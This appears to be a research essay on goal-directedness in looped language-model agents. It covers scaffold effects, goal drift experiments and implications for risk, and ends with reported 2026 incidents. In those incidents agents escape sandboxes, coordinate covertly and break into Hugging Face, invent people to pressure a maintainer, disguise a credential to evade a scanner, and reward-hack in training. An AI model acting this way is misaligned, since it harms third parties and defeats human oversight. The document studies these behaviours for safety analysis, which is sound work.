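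OpenAI had complained about the first kind of test in July, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). OpenAI describes how an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, played in ARC Prize's official scaffold. The model could see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the reasoning behind them, so it had to work out the game again before every action. The scaffold also deleted the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and condensed the history instead of deleting the oldest messages, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it used a sixth as many output tokens. OpenAI has an obvious interest in higher scores, but ARC Prize's own results for Astra suggest the same effect.

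It is not clear how much each change contributed. The bottom row of the table suggests that retained reasoning isn't the whole explanation. If the setting "none" really switches private reasoning off, the Provider Adapter has little to retain, yet the gap is still more than 60 points. Oddly, Astra did better in the Standard harness with no reasoning than with a little. Perhaps without private reasoning it wrote more of its reasoning in the visible notes, which the Standard harness keeps. This is a guess, but comparing the notes could test it.

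In the Standard harness, Sol scored 7.8% and Astra scored 62.7%. Astra scored 99.9% with a new scaffold and effort setting. The new model therefore accounts for about 55 points of the difference between 7.8% and 99.9%, and the new scaffold and effort setting for the other 37. According to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, many news reports, including one of TNW's own, compared those two figures as though only the model had changed.

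### Is managing the history part of the loop?

Both of these scaffolds run Astra in a loop, so the gap between them can't show what a loop adds to a bare model. Whether the gap shows that something other than the loop matters depends on what counts as part of the loop.

A plain loop appends each output and result to the history and deletes nothing, so it keeps the model's reasoning if that reasoning is part of its output. The Standard harness discards the reasoning, and in this respect it does less than a plain loop. Condensing the history is an additional step that the six-line loop doesn't have. It belongs to the rest of the scaffold and becomes necessary only when the history outgrows the model's context. Rombaut classifies the control loop under "control architecture" and condensing under "resource management". The 13 coding agents in Rombaut's sample use seven different strategies to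 handle long histories.

We shouldn't make too much of this distinction, though, because a loop without a history can only repeat itself. If the scaffold deleted everything after each turn, Astra would receive the same instructions every time and could only sample another first move. With a full record, the same model run by the same few lines of code can discover that a switch moves a wall and use this twenty turns later. The Standard harness is somewhere between these two cases.

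Someone who thinks the loop only repeats the model's choices can argue that all the puzzle-solving happened in model calls and that the Standard harness merely got in the way, just as people do worse if somebody keeps taking their notebook. That is a fair point about where the intelligence comes from, but a tester who had studied Astra's individual moves could not have predicted whether it would score 63% or 99% without knowing what the scaffold would keep. Supporters of the whole-system view can add that Astra's weights don't change during a game, so a plan lasting many turns has to be stored outside them between calls.

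Training may also matter. OpenAI says it trains its models with their reasoning retained, so the Standard harness also gives them an unfamiliar kind of history. Unfamiliar history could also partly explain MiniMax's result, in which a model did worse after its developers removed its earlier reasoning. Testing a model whose training had always discarded its reasoning would help separate the two effects. If it gained as much from the Provider Adapter as Astra did, the benefit would come from the history itself, and if it gained little, most of Astra's advantage would come from having learned to use such a history.

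ARC Prize also tried Astra in a third scaffold, where it could run its own code. For a maze game with guards, Astra first wrote a program to find routes, then added others to handle combat and moving patrols, and used another script to check its predictions against what happened. Ordinary search code then did some of the planning, as it does in the message system. But here the model, not OpenAI or the scaffold's developers, wrote that code during the run, in response to what it encountered in the game.

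## Does a looped model hold and pursue a goal?

Partway through a maze game, Astra wrote a program to find routes, as a system trying to reach the exit would. But the model learned from a great deal of text by programmers, and a programmer stuck in a maze game might do the same. A run can look purposeful even if the model only produces likely next actions. To tell whether the model is pursuing a goal, a tester has to change the situation so that the goal requires a different action from the one that usually comes next.

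### Changing the obstacle, the route or the payoff

Samengo (2017) points out in *The role of the observer in goal-directed behavior* that goal-directed systems are flexible. They reach the goal from many starting points and can usually get around obstacles. A tester can therefore change the starting point, block the route (for example, by locking the README) or make the outcome worthless (by telling the system the user no longer wants the diagram), and see whether the system's actions change to suit the goal.

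Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, use a similar test to separate a reflex from a strategy. Their example is a dog that whines at the door as if it needed the toilet, but plays in the garden once it is let out. If the owner is clearly sceptical and the dog just keeps whining, it has probably only learned that whining opens the door. A dog that whined to make its owner believe it needed the toilet should give up or try something else.

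These tests are harder to apply to language models, because people write so much about getting around obstacles. Even a model that only continues transcripts may find another way to deliver the diagram when the README is locked. Making the diagram worthless is a more informative test, because the usual next action is no longer useful.

### How much of its ability does a model use?

A system can also fail because it lacks the ability, however firmly it is directed at the goal. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, try to separate the two by measuring how much of its relevant ability a model uses. Let $R$ be the model's average result on a task, $R_0$ the result of acting at random, and $R^*$ the result the model would get if it made full use of its abilities. Its goal-directedness is

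$$GD = \frac{R - R_0}{R^* - R_0},$$

which is 0 for a model that does no better than chance and 1 for a model that does as well as it can.

In one of their tasks, the model has to build the tallest possible tower out of two blocks. The blocks are between 5 and 10 cm high, and the model can measure them as often as it likes, but each measurement has a random error of about 10%. With five blocks to choose from, a random pair averages 15 cm and the tallest pair averages 17.5 cm. Suppose that two models get these results (the figures for the models are invented):

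| | Random choice | With full use of its ability | Actual tower | Goal-directedness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 15.0 cm | 16.0 cm | 16.0 cm | 1 |
| Model B | 15.0 cm | 17.4 cm | 16.2 cm | 0.5 |

Both models fall short of 17.5 cm. Model A measures poorly but performs as well as its ability allows. Model B builds the taller tower but achieves only half the gain it was capable of. Ranking the models by tower height alone would therefore give the wrong order for how well they pursue the goal.

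To estimate $R^*$, Everitt and colleagues first gave each model the measuring task alone and recorded its errors. They then simulated how tall its towers would be if it made errors of that size and always picked the two blocks that seemed tallest. Other tasks were to plan how to divide the blocks into two towers of nearly equal height, to build those towers, and to do both without knowing the heights in advance.

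In tests in spring 2025, eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic each took fewer measurements when measuring was a step in a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro, for example, measured each of five blocks once and got three readings above 10 cm, the maximum height of a block. It wrote that it should probably measure again, but "for now, I'll proceed", and built a poor tower. Repeating the measurements would have helped a lot. If one block is 10 cm high and another 9 cm, single measurements put them in the wrong order about 23% of the time, and averages of nine measurements do so about 1% of the time.

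Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to full goal-directedness. They scored very highly on building the two towers, even though the environment replaced 20% of their actions with random ones and sometimes added irrelevant text from Wikipedia. This is fairly good evidence that they could pursue a goal given in a prompt despite obstacles. The models' ranking was similar across tasks, and broadly similar in another test where a tower fell and the model could rebuild it or give up. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its towers, but they remained far below the level its measuring ability allowed.

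A low score doesn't show that a model has no goal. Developers may have trained it to give short outputs and finish promptly, and it may be settling for a worse tower to finish sooner. Everitt and colleagues measured directedness only towards the goal in the prompt. A high score is ambiguous too, since a short program that measured every block twenty times and stacked the tallest two would score close to 1.

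The study also can't show what a loop contributes. Everitt and colleagues call their models unscaffolded, meaning that they added no planning software, but the models still chose an action, read the result and acted again. The measuring test they used to estimate ability ran in the same kind of loop as the tower task.

### Looking for plans inside the model

Testers can also look for a goal in the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while producing its output. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) combined this with tests of behaviour in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*. They had GPT-OSS-20B, a small reasoning model from OpenAI, navigate grids of 7 × 7 to 15 × 15 squares towards a goal square, one move at a time. The grids ranged from open floors to mazes, and the model could always see the whole grid.

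The model made more wrong moves on larger grids and in denser mazes. When Arghal and colleagues rotated or reflected a grid, or swapped the start with the goal, the model's performance did not change significantly. A model that had only learned to favour, say, moving right would have done worse on some of these versions.

They also tested the payoff. In one environment, a locked door blocked the way and the model needed a key to open it. It fetched the key and reached the goal in every run. In another, they removed the door, which made the key useless, and the model picked it up in only 17% of runs. So the model mostly treated the key as a means to an end. But when it made a wrong move in the environment without a door, the move was towards the key 75% of the time. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model associates keys with progress in games, which is how a predictor of game transcripts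 would go wrong. (In a third environment, with two equally short routes, it took the route with a useless key about two-thirds of the time. Since the detour cost nothing, this doesn't count against its having the goal.)

A probe is a small network trained to predict a fact from the activations of a larger one. Using activations from before the model began to reason, a probe correctly identified what was on a given square about 70% of the time. It placed the model and the goal within two squares of their true positions on average, but was imprecise about walls. A simpler, linear probe was only 39% accurate on the 11 × 11 grids.

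The map decoded by the probe helps explain some of the model's mistakes. On average, 58% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on this map. A model with an imprecise representation of the goal's position can head for the wrong square while still trying to reach the goal. Some of these matches must be due to chance, because on open ground two of the four directions often lead closer to a given square. Finding the goal's position in the activations also doesn't show that the model has a goal, because the prompt contains that position and a model that only described the grid would need to encode it too.

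Evidence of a plan would be more telling. Arghal and colleagues trained another probe to predict the model's next ten moves all at once, so that the probe could not build a route by extending its own earlier guesses. The share of runs in which it got the opening moves right was well above what random guessing would give:

| Opening moves predicted correctly | Before reasoning | After reasoning | Random guessing |
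|---|---|---|---|
| The first move | 41.5% | 66.5% | 25% |
| The first five moves | 7.3% | lower than before reasoning | 0.1% |

After the model had reasoned, its next move was easier to decode from its activations, but longer sequences of moves were harder to decode. The map was also harder to decode, with the probe's accuracy falling from 75% to 60%. Arghal and colleagues suggest that reasoning shifts the activations from representing the surroundings and the longer route towards representing the immediate choice of action.

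The evidence for long plans is weaker than the table suggests, because routes are repetitive. Suppose each move has a 70% chance of repeating the one before (an invented figure). A probe that picked a direction at random and predicted it for five moves in a row would then be right about all five 0.25 × 0.7⁴ = 6% of the time, which is close to 7.3%. The model may well plan several moves ahead, but beating random guessing is weak evidence that it does.

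It is also uncertain whether the model uses the information the probes found. Arghal and colleagues replaced some of the model's activations with ones from a grid where the model or the goal was in a different place. Its choices changed only when they replaced the activations at every layer, either at the tokens describing the grid or at the last token before the action. Replacing every layer at the grid's tokens is nearly the same as giving the model a different grid, so that result adds little evidence that the model uses this information.

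Because the model was given the whole grid on every turn, it didn't need any information from earlier turns. Separate calls that each picked a good move from the current position could have produced every successful run. Arghal and colleagues chose this set-up partly because language models, including the strongest they tried, did badly when given only part of the grid, often retracing their steps. In that harder version, the history would have to contain part of the plan.

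### Keeping a goal under pressure

A system that pursues a goal should keep pursuing it over many turns unless it has a reason to stop. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, tested this with a simulated investment firm, Apex Capital. The system prompt made the model the firm's portfolio manager and gave it a goal, such as minimising the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. Each turn was a quarter of trading, in which the model received new prices and could use tools to buy and sell stocks. No stock offered both low emissions and high profit, so the trades showed which goal the model was following.

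In the first experiment, the model received news of rivals doing better and emails from unhappy stakeholders for 30 quarters. None of these messages directly told it to change its goal. Arike and colleagues compared the share of its budget that went into stocks that served its goal with the share in a run without pressure. If the share was 80% without pressure and 60% with it, the drift score would be 0.2.

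The models were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. When the prompt only stated the goal, all four drifted, with scores of 0.25 to 0.37 for the low-emissions goal and 0.51 to 0.93 for the profit goal. The more capable models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, drifted most from the profit goal. Drift fell sharply when the prompt told the models that the stated goal was their only one and that they should completely ignore the other.

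Some of the drift under the simpler prompt may be a reasonable response to unclear instructions. A human manager told to maximise profit might also conclude that the firm wanted something else after hearing from one investor after another about polluted groundwater. Arike and colleagues found that messages worked best when they appealed to helpfulness, harmlessness or honesty, the qualities that developers train into assistants. The models may have been weighing the goal in the prompt against these qualities rather than forgetting it.

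The second experiment is harder to explain in this way. The model first had to pursue profit for up to 64 quarters to fund low emissions later. Once the fund reached a certain size, the model had to notice, switch to low-emission stocks and sell the others. The prompt stated all of this in strong terms. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 quarters of pursuing profit. Claude 3.5 Sonnet continued to buy the right stocks in all 240 runs, some with more than 90,000 tokens of history, and its only error in the hardest runs was keeping a few stocks it should have sold. The other models also erred more by keeping the wrong stocks than by buying them.

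To find the cause, Arike and colleagues replaced the profit phase with one equally long message that repeated a single token. Most of the drift disappeared, so distance from the prompt was not the main cause. They then kept the phase but replaced the model's outputs in it with random text. Drift scores rose with the number of random outputs. They took this as suggestive evidence that models copy the pattern of their past behaviour, much as in self-conditioning. But a model that copies random text can't call the trading tools, so it gets the highest drift score without pursuing any other goal. The experiment is therefore better evidence that models copy their history than that copying changes their goals.

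### Inheriting another model's drift

Newer models drift much less in the original test. Menon, Saebo and colleagues ran it on models from 2025, including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B (*Inherited Goal Drift*, 2026). With profit as the goal and a strongly worded prompt, all these models showed practically no drift over 30 quarters of pressure. Only GPT-4o mini, which they included for comparison, drifted.

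Menon and colleagues then let GPT-4o mini run the fund for 30 quarters, until it had drifted towards low emissions, and gave its whole history to a newer model, which ran the fund for the next ten quarters. The prompt and the goal stayed the same. Qwen3 and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash inherited the drift and generally made it worse. In another experiment, each model pursued profit for 15 quarters, and then they rewrote the system prompt to ask for low emissions instead, without announcing the change.

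| Model | After taking over the drifted run | After the prompt changed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini | returned to the assigned goal | followed the new goal |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, thinking | seemed to identify the goal but pursued it poorly | followed the new goal |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, standard | continued the drift | followed the new goal |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, thinking | seemed to identify the goal but pursued it poorly | usually followed the new goal |
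| Claude Sonnet 4.5, standard | showed some drift | kept to the old goal |
| Qwen3-235B | continued the drift | kept to the old goal |

In the takeover, the newer model inherited GPT-4o mini's portfolio as well as its history. In a version where the goal switched, most of the newer models spent new money on the right stocks but failed to sell the old ones. A clearer prompt helped GPT-5 mini in particular. It drifted somewhat when the prompt didn't explicitly say that the budget included stocks the fund already held, but not at all when it did. So part of what looks like an inherited goal may be confusion about whether to sell stocks that another model bought.

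That explanation doesn't cover Qwen3 and Gemini, which went on to make the portfolio worse. But all the takeovers in this experiment continued the same GPT-4o mini run, and results varied a lot across the ten repetitions for each model. The effect was also much weaker in a simulated emergency room, where the prompt told the model to put insured patients first and the pressure was to treat the sickest first. Only Qwen3 still showed notable drift there after taking over a drifted run. Menon and colleagues think the simpler task of sorting a queue may have made recovery easier.

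### Does the goal belong to the model, the prompt or the history?

In the takeover experiment, GPT-5.1 and Qwen3 pursued different goals when given the same prompt and the same history, so the difference must come from the models. Qwen3's goal also depended on the history, since it pursued profit when it had written the history itself. GPT-5.1 changed its goal when only the prompt changed. The model, the history and the prompt can each determine which goal the system pursues, depending on what the other two are.

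The prompt states a goal, the history supplies examples of behaviour that may or may not fit it, and the model's dispositions determine which of the two the system follows. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini hold that a stored sentence is a desire only if it comes with the right dispositions. By that standard, the sentence about profit works as a desire in GPT-5.1's run but not in Qwen3's run after the takeover, although it is in the prompt both times. It seems best to say that the goal belongs to the whole system during a particular run, and that it depends on the prompt much more reliably in some models than in others.

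Obedience to the prompt does not fully explain reliability. When Menon and colleagues gave models a user message that directly contradicted the system prompt, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini followed the system prompt every time. Qwen3 followed it less often than they did but more often than the Gemini and Claude models, even though it was the worst at resisting drift.

Models also bring values of their own. *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (2026) tested GPT-5 mini, Haiku 4.5 and Grok Code Fast 1 on realistic programming tasks under a system prompt that favoured one value over another. The models broke the prompt's rule more often when it went against security or privacy than when it supported them. This suggests that training gave them priorities the prompt did not state. These priorities were not fixed, because some models also broke rules that protected privacy after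 sustained pressure from the code base.

The scaffold can cause drift by leaving the goal out of the model's context. *The LLM Proposes, the Executive Disposes* (2026) distinguishes "commitment drift", where the intention is missing from later contexts, from "binding drift", where the goal and its object are both present but the model loses the connection between them. The delivery assistant that gave out a phone number had lost a rule through commitment drift. Keeping the goal in the prompt doesn't always prevent drift, since Apex Capital's managers drifted even though theirs was there throughout.

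Goal drift remains a problem for current systems. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (October 2026) describes it as hard to catch during a run because it builds up from actions that each look plausible. The paper trains a second agent to notice and correct drift. As with Aider's retry rule, any persistence this adds comes from outside the model that picks the actions. *ContextEcho* (2026) compared 23 models and found that even frontier models can drift from their usual assistant persona after long coding sessions. That alone is not goal drift, since a model can describe itself differently and still go on fixing the same bug.

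### What behaviour leaves open

A system that passes every existing test might still be pursuing a different goal from the one it seems to pursue. If nobody interferes, a model should buy profitable stocks whether its goal is to maximise profit, do what the system prompt says or carry on as before. Rewriting the prompt distinguishes following the prompt from the other two goals, and giving the model a history of drifting from the goal distinguishes carrying on as before from the rest. But other goals will always fit the results, such as doing whatever an evaluator would like to see. Menon and colleagues saw signs in some transcripts that the models had detected that they were being tested.

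Beliefs add a further difficulty. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, prove that it arises even when the goal is known and the system always acts on it perfectly. In their example, a medical AI chooses between two treatments, and its goal is for patients to recover. It has learned exactly how often each treatment works. A hospital then gives every patient a second drug that improves their blood pressure. Two sets of beliefs about the patients fit everything the AI has seen and done, but lead to opposite choices:

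| | Treatment A works | Treatment B works | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the second drug, on either set of beliefs | 40% | 60% | B |
| With the second drug, on the first set of beliefs | 20% | 80% | B |
| With the second drug, on the other set | 80% | 40% | A |

The two sets of beliefs differ only about the three-fifths of patients who didn't already have good blood pressure, because nobody has seen how those patients respond once their blood pressure improves. An observer who saw the AI switch to treatment A might conclude that it no longer cared about recovery, when it only had beliefs the observer didn't expect.

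In other cases, past behaviour does rule out some choices, and Bellot and colleagues show that observing a system in more environments rules out more. But if the AI pursues some unknown substitute for recovery, an observer can't use past behaviour to predict anything about its choices in a new setting without assuming how that substitute relates to recovery.

Smith and colleagues argue that it is especially hard to work out a language model's goals and beliefs from its behavior. We can usually guess that an animal wants food or safety, and then we can often infer what it believes from what it does. With a language model, both the goals and the beliefs are uncertain, and a change in the prompt can alter either. When a system prompt told Gemini that it was Qwen, another company's model, Gemini acted as though it really believed this, but it easily dropped a more far-fetched role. Likewise,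 a model working as a portfolio manager at Apex Capital could be pursuing low emissions or, as in the role-play account, playing a character who does, and its trades would look the same either way.

*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) concludes that neither behaviour nor internal probes can measure goal-directedness objectively. That goes too far if it means that test results are a matter of taste. Whether GPT-5.1 or Qwen3 sells the wrong stocks after a takeover is a matter of fact. But different descriptions of the goal can predict the same results, and which of them to prefer remains an open question. For many purposes, it is enough to know how the system will behave when the obstacle, the history or the payoff changes.

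### The same predictor with and without a loop

None of these experiments compares the same base model with and without a loop. Every model had further training as an assistant or a reasoner, and most of the tests ran entirely in a loop. The experiments can show that some looped models pursue goals fairly well, but not whether this ability comes from the loop, the further training or the base model.

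A suitable experiment could train a small model from scratch. *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026) does this with a transformer, training it first on chains of simple rewriting steps and then, using reinforcement learning, on a task with a goal. The researchers can classify every run exactly in this setup, whereas with an ordinary language model it is usually unclear whether a new behaviour was already in the training data.

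To study the effect of the loop, researchers could train a model only to predict records of players walking through grids with keys and doors. Each record would begin with the player's goal and include everything the player could see, so that the model would not treat guesses as expertise, as in the share trader example. The researchers would leave out events such as a door locking itself halfway through a game or a goal becoming worthless. They would then freeze the model's weights and test the model on those events under four conditions.

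| Condition | What the model receives |
|---|---|
| One call | the grid and the goal, from which it writes the whole route |
| Loop without feedback | a report after each move that the move worked, whether or not it did |
| Loop with feedback | the real result of each move |
| One call on a written history | a history, composed by the researchers, in which the same event has just happened |

When a door locks unexpectedly, a loop with feedback will do better than a single call, because the single call cannot find out that the door has locked. Giving the single call a written history that mentions the locked door corrects for this. If the model's answers to such histories predict how often whole runs succeed, the deflationary view is right about prediction. Comparing a loop with feedback to one without it would show how much of the improvement comes from feedback and how much from calling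 the model again.

The researchers would also rewrite the goal at the top of the history and check whether the model's response to the locked door changes to suit it. If it does, even though no record contains such a door, then a model with no training on consequences can pursue a goal in a loop. If the model only repeats moves that were common in the records, they could train a copy on the results of its own runs and repeat all four conditions. If the copy then succeeds where the original failed, that would support the view that training on consequences makes a model an agent.

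Results from a small model in a grid might not apply to a large one. To address this, the researchers in the study of rewriting chains checked its central result in Qwen3-4B, an ordinary language model, on the task of simplifying circuits. A similar check here would need a large base model, whose training text probably includes many transcripts of agents at work, so researchers would have to invent obstacles that are unlikely to appear in any of those transcripts.

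## What the answer implies for risk from autonomous systems

Developers have to decide what to test and what to restrict before an experiment like that can settle what a loop adds, because they already let looped models run for days with access to real computers. The four positions have partly different implications for those decisions.

### What each position recommends

If the loop only repeats the model's choices, developers should test the model. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young distinguish a model's capabilities from its propensities, since a model may know how to break into a server without tending to do so. A tester who holds the deflationary view would measure propensities with realistic single calls and expect the results to hold in any plain loop. But the standard has to be much stricter than for a chatbot. Suppose that a model takes a seriously harmful action in one call out of 100,000,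 and that calls are independent (both are invented assumptions). A ten-call chat then includes such an action with probability 0.01%, and a run of 10,000 calls includes one with probability

$$1 - (1 - 0.00001)^{10{,}000} \approx 9.5\%.$$

A company that starts 1,000 of these runs should expect about 95 of them to include a seriously harmful action. Repetition can therefore make a system dangerous even if it adds nothing relevant to agency.

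If the whole system is the agent, a test result applies only to the configuration tested. Gringras's map-reduce results give this some support. The developer should repeat the tests after changing the prompts, tools or memory, and should limit affordances, run length and memory to what the task needs. Stored notes, for example, can carry a harmful plan from one call to the next. Even a test of the deployed configuration relies on what Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young call situation-generalization, the assumption that the system will behave in new situations as it did in the tested ones.

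If training on consequences makes a model an agent, the developer should check what that training rewarded. Tasks with no honest solution are a particular danger, because a model can earn a reward on them only by cheating. Companies that buy access to a model can't check this, because they don't see the training.

People who think a loop can never make a language model an agent have no reason to expect less harm from it. A system can delete a company's database if it can issue the command and has permission to run it, whether or not it has a self. Their view does affect who should answer for the damage. Fines and prison deter people because people have something to lose. On this view the system doesn't, so the legal duties have to fall on whoever builds or operates it.

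All four positions support some of the same precautions. A server that rejects a harmful command protects the database whatever produced it, and so does an operator who can see the whole run and stop it. The positions differ more about when a developer could safely relax these precautions. On the deflationary view, good results on single calls would be enough, but someone who thinks that training makes a system an agent would also want to see the training records.

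### Three incidents from 2026

Three incidents made public in summer 2026 show how this advice works in practice. All the models had been trained on agent tasks, so the incidents are evidence of how such systems behave but do not show what a loop adds to a predictor.

The largest incident began in July as an OpenAI test of hacking ability. OpenAI told tens of thousands of agents to exploit a specified flaw in a piece of software. It ran each agent in a sandbox, an environment supposed to isolate it from the internet and the other agents. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how some agents began leaving notes for one another in a shared service for installing software. Within about five days, roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them had helped break into Hugging Face,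 a company that hosts models and datasets. About 95% of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. According to OpenAI, the agents gained administrator-level access to part of Hugging Face's systems and downloaded four private code repositories.

Many of these agents had impossible tasks because the specified flaw gave no way in. Within hours they found another way to produce the right answers, but judging by their messages, they assumed that a grader would read their transcripts and fail any agent that hadn't used the flaw. METR concludes that they broke into Hugging Face mainly to learn how this grader worked, though OpenAI puts more weight on a search for solutions. OpenAI had set up no such check, so the agents could have submitted their answers and passed. Someone who knew their goal and the real grading rules would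 have expected them to do that. As in Bellot and colleagues' medical example, knowing a system's goal isn't enough to predict its behaviour if you don't know its beliefs.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) also had trouble with a hacking test in July. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 attempts by agents, built on seven models, to solve a challenge on a simulated network. In ten of these attempts, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to pressure a maintainer. A human reviewer rejected the code. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

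OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a milder case. While OpenAI was evaluating a model designed to work alone for very long periods, the model improved an entry in a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI had told it to post the results only on Slack, a messaging app, but the contest's instructions were to submit entries on the code-sharing site GitHub. The model spent an hour finding a flaw in its sandbox, then submitted a public entry. OpenAI quickly closed the entry, but other contestants had already seen it, and six later records cite it.

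### Access

AISI had given its agents open internet access and switched off the developers' safety filters to measure the most the models could do. None of its agents tried to break out of the sandbox. OpenAI had blocked outside access in both of its cases, but its agents found ways around the barrier. The service they used for their messages was there only to install software. Limiting affordances is therefore harder than it sounds, because a system that is good at finding flaws can add to its affordances while it runs.

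All seven of AISI's models had access, but only two took any of the 19 actions, so access doesn't fully explain them. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17, in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took two, in one of its 35 runs. The other five models took none in 44 runs. These differences are a reason to test the model, whatever else a developer tests.

The best evidence for testing each configuration comes from OpenAI, which had run its hacking test without the filters, system prompt and reviewing software that its products use. It later measured how often a model attacks infrastructure during this test, and reports that the rate can fall more than a hundredfold with ChatGPT's scaffold and system prompt. But "can" suggests a best case, and OpenAI does not give the actual rates. It also changed the scaffold and the prompt together, so part of the drop might appear in a single model call with the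 same prompt.

Even a hundredfold drop in the attack rate may not be enough. If the rate fell from one run in 100 to one in 10,000 (invented figures), 20,000 runs would still produce about two attacks. In July, one agent's discovery was enough to start hundreds of others on the same attack.

### Run length and impossible tasks

OpenAI's hacking test has 898 tasks, including 198 that no model has ever solved. These unsolved tasks are 22% of the test, but according to OpenAI they made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. This may be partly because agents with solvable tasks finished and stopped. However, OpenAI also set different limits on how much the agents could reason, and agents with higher limits were more likely to join the board.

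This could happen simply because the model is called many times, with the same small chance of going out of bounds on each call. Or the chance may rise as failed attempts accumulate in the history, in which case tests with fresh histories would underestimate the risk. OpenAI's figures don't separate the two explanations, but a developer could by comparing how often calls go out of bounds early and late in runs on the same task.

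Some evidence suggests that behaviour changes during a run. In its post on long-running models, OpenAI reports that its models became worse at remembering instructions on long runs, and that training them to remember kept them aligned for longer. It also reports that earlier models would stop and return to the user when a sandbox blocked them, while the new one often kept trying.

OpenAI argues that a series of steps can each look acceptable and still lead to something nobody would approve. This is a good reason to monitor whole runs, but OpenAI's example is weak. An automated scanner had stopped the model from using a credential, so the model disguised the credential. It wrote to the user that it was doing this to avoid the scanner, so anyone reading that one step would have seen the problem.

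In some of AISI's runs, agents went out of bounds after a mistake in the prompt made it look as though no legitimate solution existed. They also did so in runs where they had all the instructions they needed, so impossible tasks don't fully explain the behavior either.

### Messages between agents

The message board let OpenAI's agents do things that a longer run would not have allowed. An agent's run ends when it submits its answer, so it can't find out how the grading works. Some agents left behind scripts that reported on the grading after their runs had ended, and other agents read those reports. The agent that started the board passed its notes to a newcomer with the same task and a much larger budget, which went on to direct hundreds of others. Hundreds of agents wrote on the board at once, and a plan could continue there after the run that began it had ended.

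Some agents ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own chance of passing, because the results would help the others. This behavior doesn't fit the goal OpenAI had assigned each agent, to solve its own task. It also suggests that a group of agents can do damage even if its members have no strong drive towards self-preservation.

The messages affected which actions the agents would take. Of the 533 agents already active on the board, more than 90% quickly joined the attack on Hugging Face. One noted in its reasoning that the attack was out of scope but continued because "task impossible, peers doing it". Occasionally, messages led an agent to hold back. When one asked the others for consent to email a researcher about access to private data, another vetoed this as social engineering, and the first apparently dropped the idea. No agent alerted a human, and METR found only three to six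 that considered it.

Testing each agent alone would have missed most of this. Someone who thinks the loop only repeats the model's choices could reply that a tester can put other agents' messages into a prompt and see whether the model joins in. That test might predict the decision to join, if the tester thought of it, but it would not show what hundreds of agents could then discover together.

METR warns that its account of the coordination may be exaggerated. Its investigators had six days at OpenAI to review more than a thousand very long transcripts, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved, to read most of them.

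Shared messages played a smaller part in AISI's incident. One agent left public notes for others working on the same challenge, and later agents reused accounts it had set up. The ten runs are therefore not independent, and we can't use Mythos 5's rate of nine out of 43 to estimate how often a fresh run would go wrong. OpenAI's long-running model got around its sandbox on its own.

### What the training had rewarded

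The research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack came from reinforcement learning that OpenAI began in May and June. METR's investigation did not cover this training, but OpenAI reviewed it afterwards and found that the training had rewarded similar behaviour. In one exercise, an agent had to recreate a hidden program by testing inputs and comparing the outputs. It found a way to reach the original program, copied it and received the reward. In another, an agent had to create a post with a particular time stamp, but the interface had no way to set one. The agent gave itself full control of the machine, changed the time and again succeeded.

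Such out-of-bounds probing became more common over one of the training runs that contributed to the model. The overall rate of unauthorised communication between agents stayed about the same, but its more serious forms rose sharply. OpenAI thinks this communication began as a by-product of teaching models to work together through an official tool.

This evidence fits the view that training makes a model an agent. But it is a correlation reported by OpenAI, which did the training and describes no comparable model trained without those rewards. The hundredfold drop with ChatGPT's scaffold and prompt also suggests that any effects of the training depended heavily on the configuration. AISI, which tests other companies' models, reports no findings on how training contributed to its incident.

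Outside researchers would need much more access to settle the matter. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR wants outside experts to be able to run the models involved and analyse their training data. In its own investigation, METR could not query the research model. It had already recorded 44 cases of large developers' agents faking results, escaping from a test environment or doing something their users had not wanted. We can't work out how common such behaviour is from that count without knowing the total number of runs.

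### Noticing and stopping a run

The precautions that all four positions support had mixed results. Through general security monitoring, AISI's security team noticed unusual traffic on 28 July and stopped every run within about an hour. But the unsanctioned actions had begun on 25 July, and nobody was watching the test itself as it ran.

Monitoring helps only if somebody is prepared to act on it. OpenAI had an earlier warning on 27 June, when a monitoring tool raised an alert during a previous round of the same hacking test. Staff traced the activity to agents that were using an improvised message board, and advised that there was no need to stop the run. OpenAI did not detect the July activity until 19 July, six days after Hugging Face had locked the agents out. Most of the agents in the attack had already stopped on 12 July, all at about the same time, for reasons that METR could not establish.

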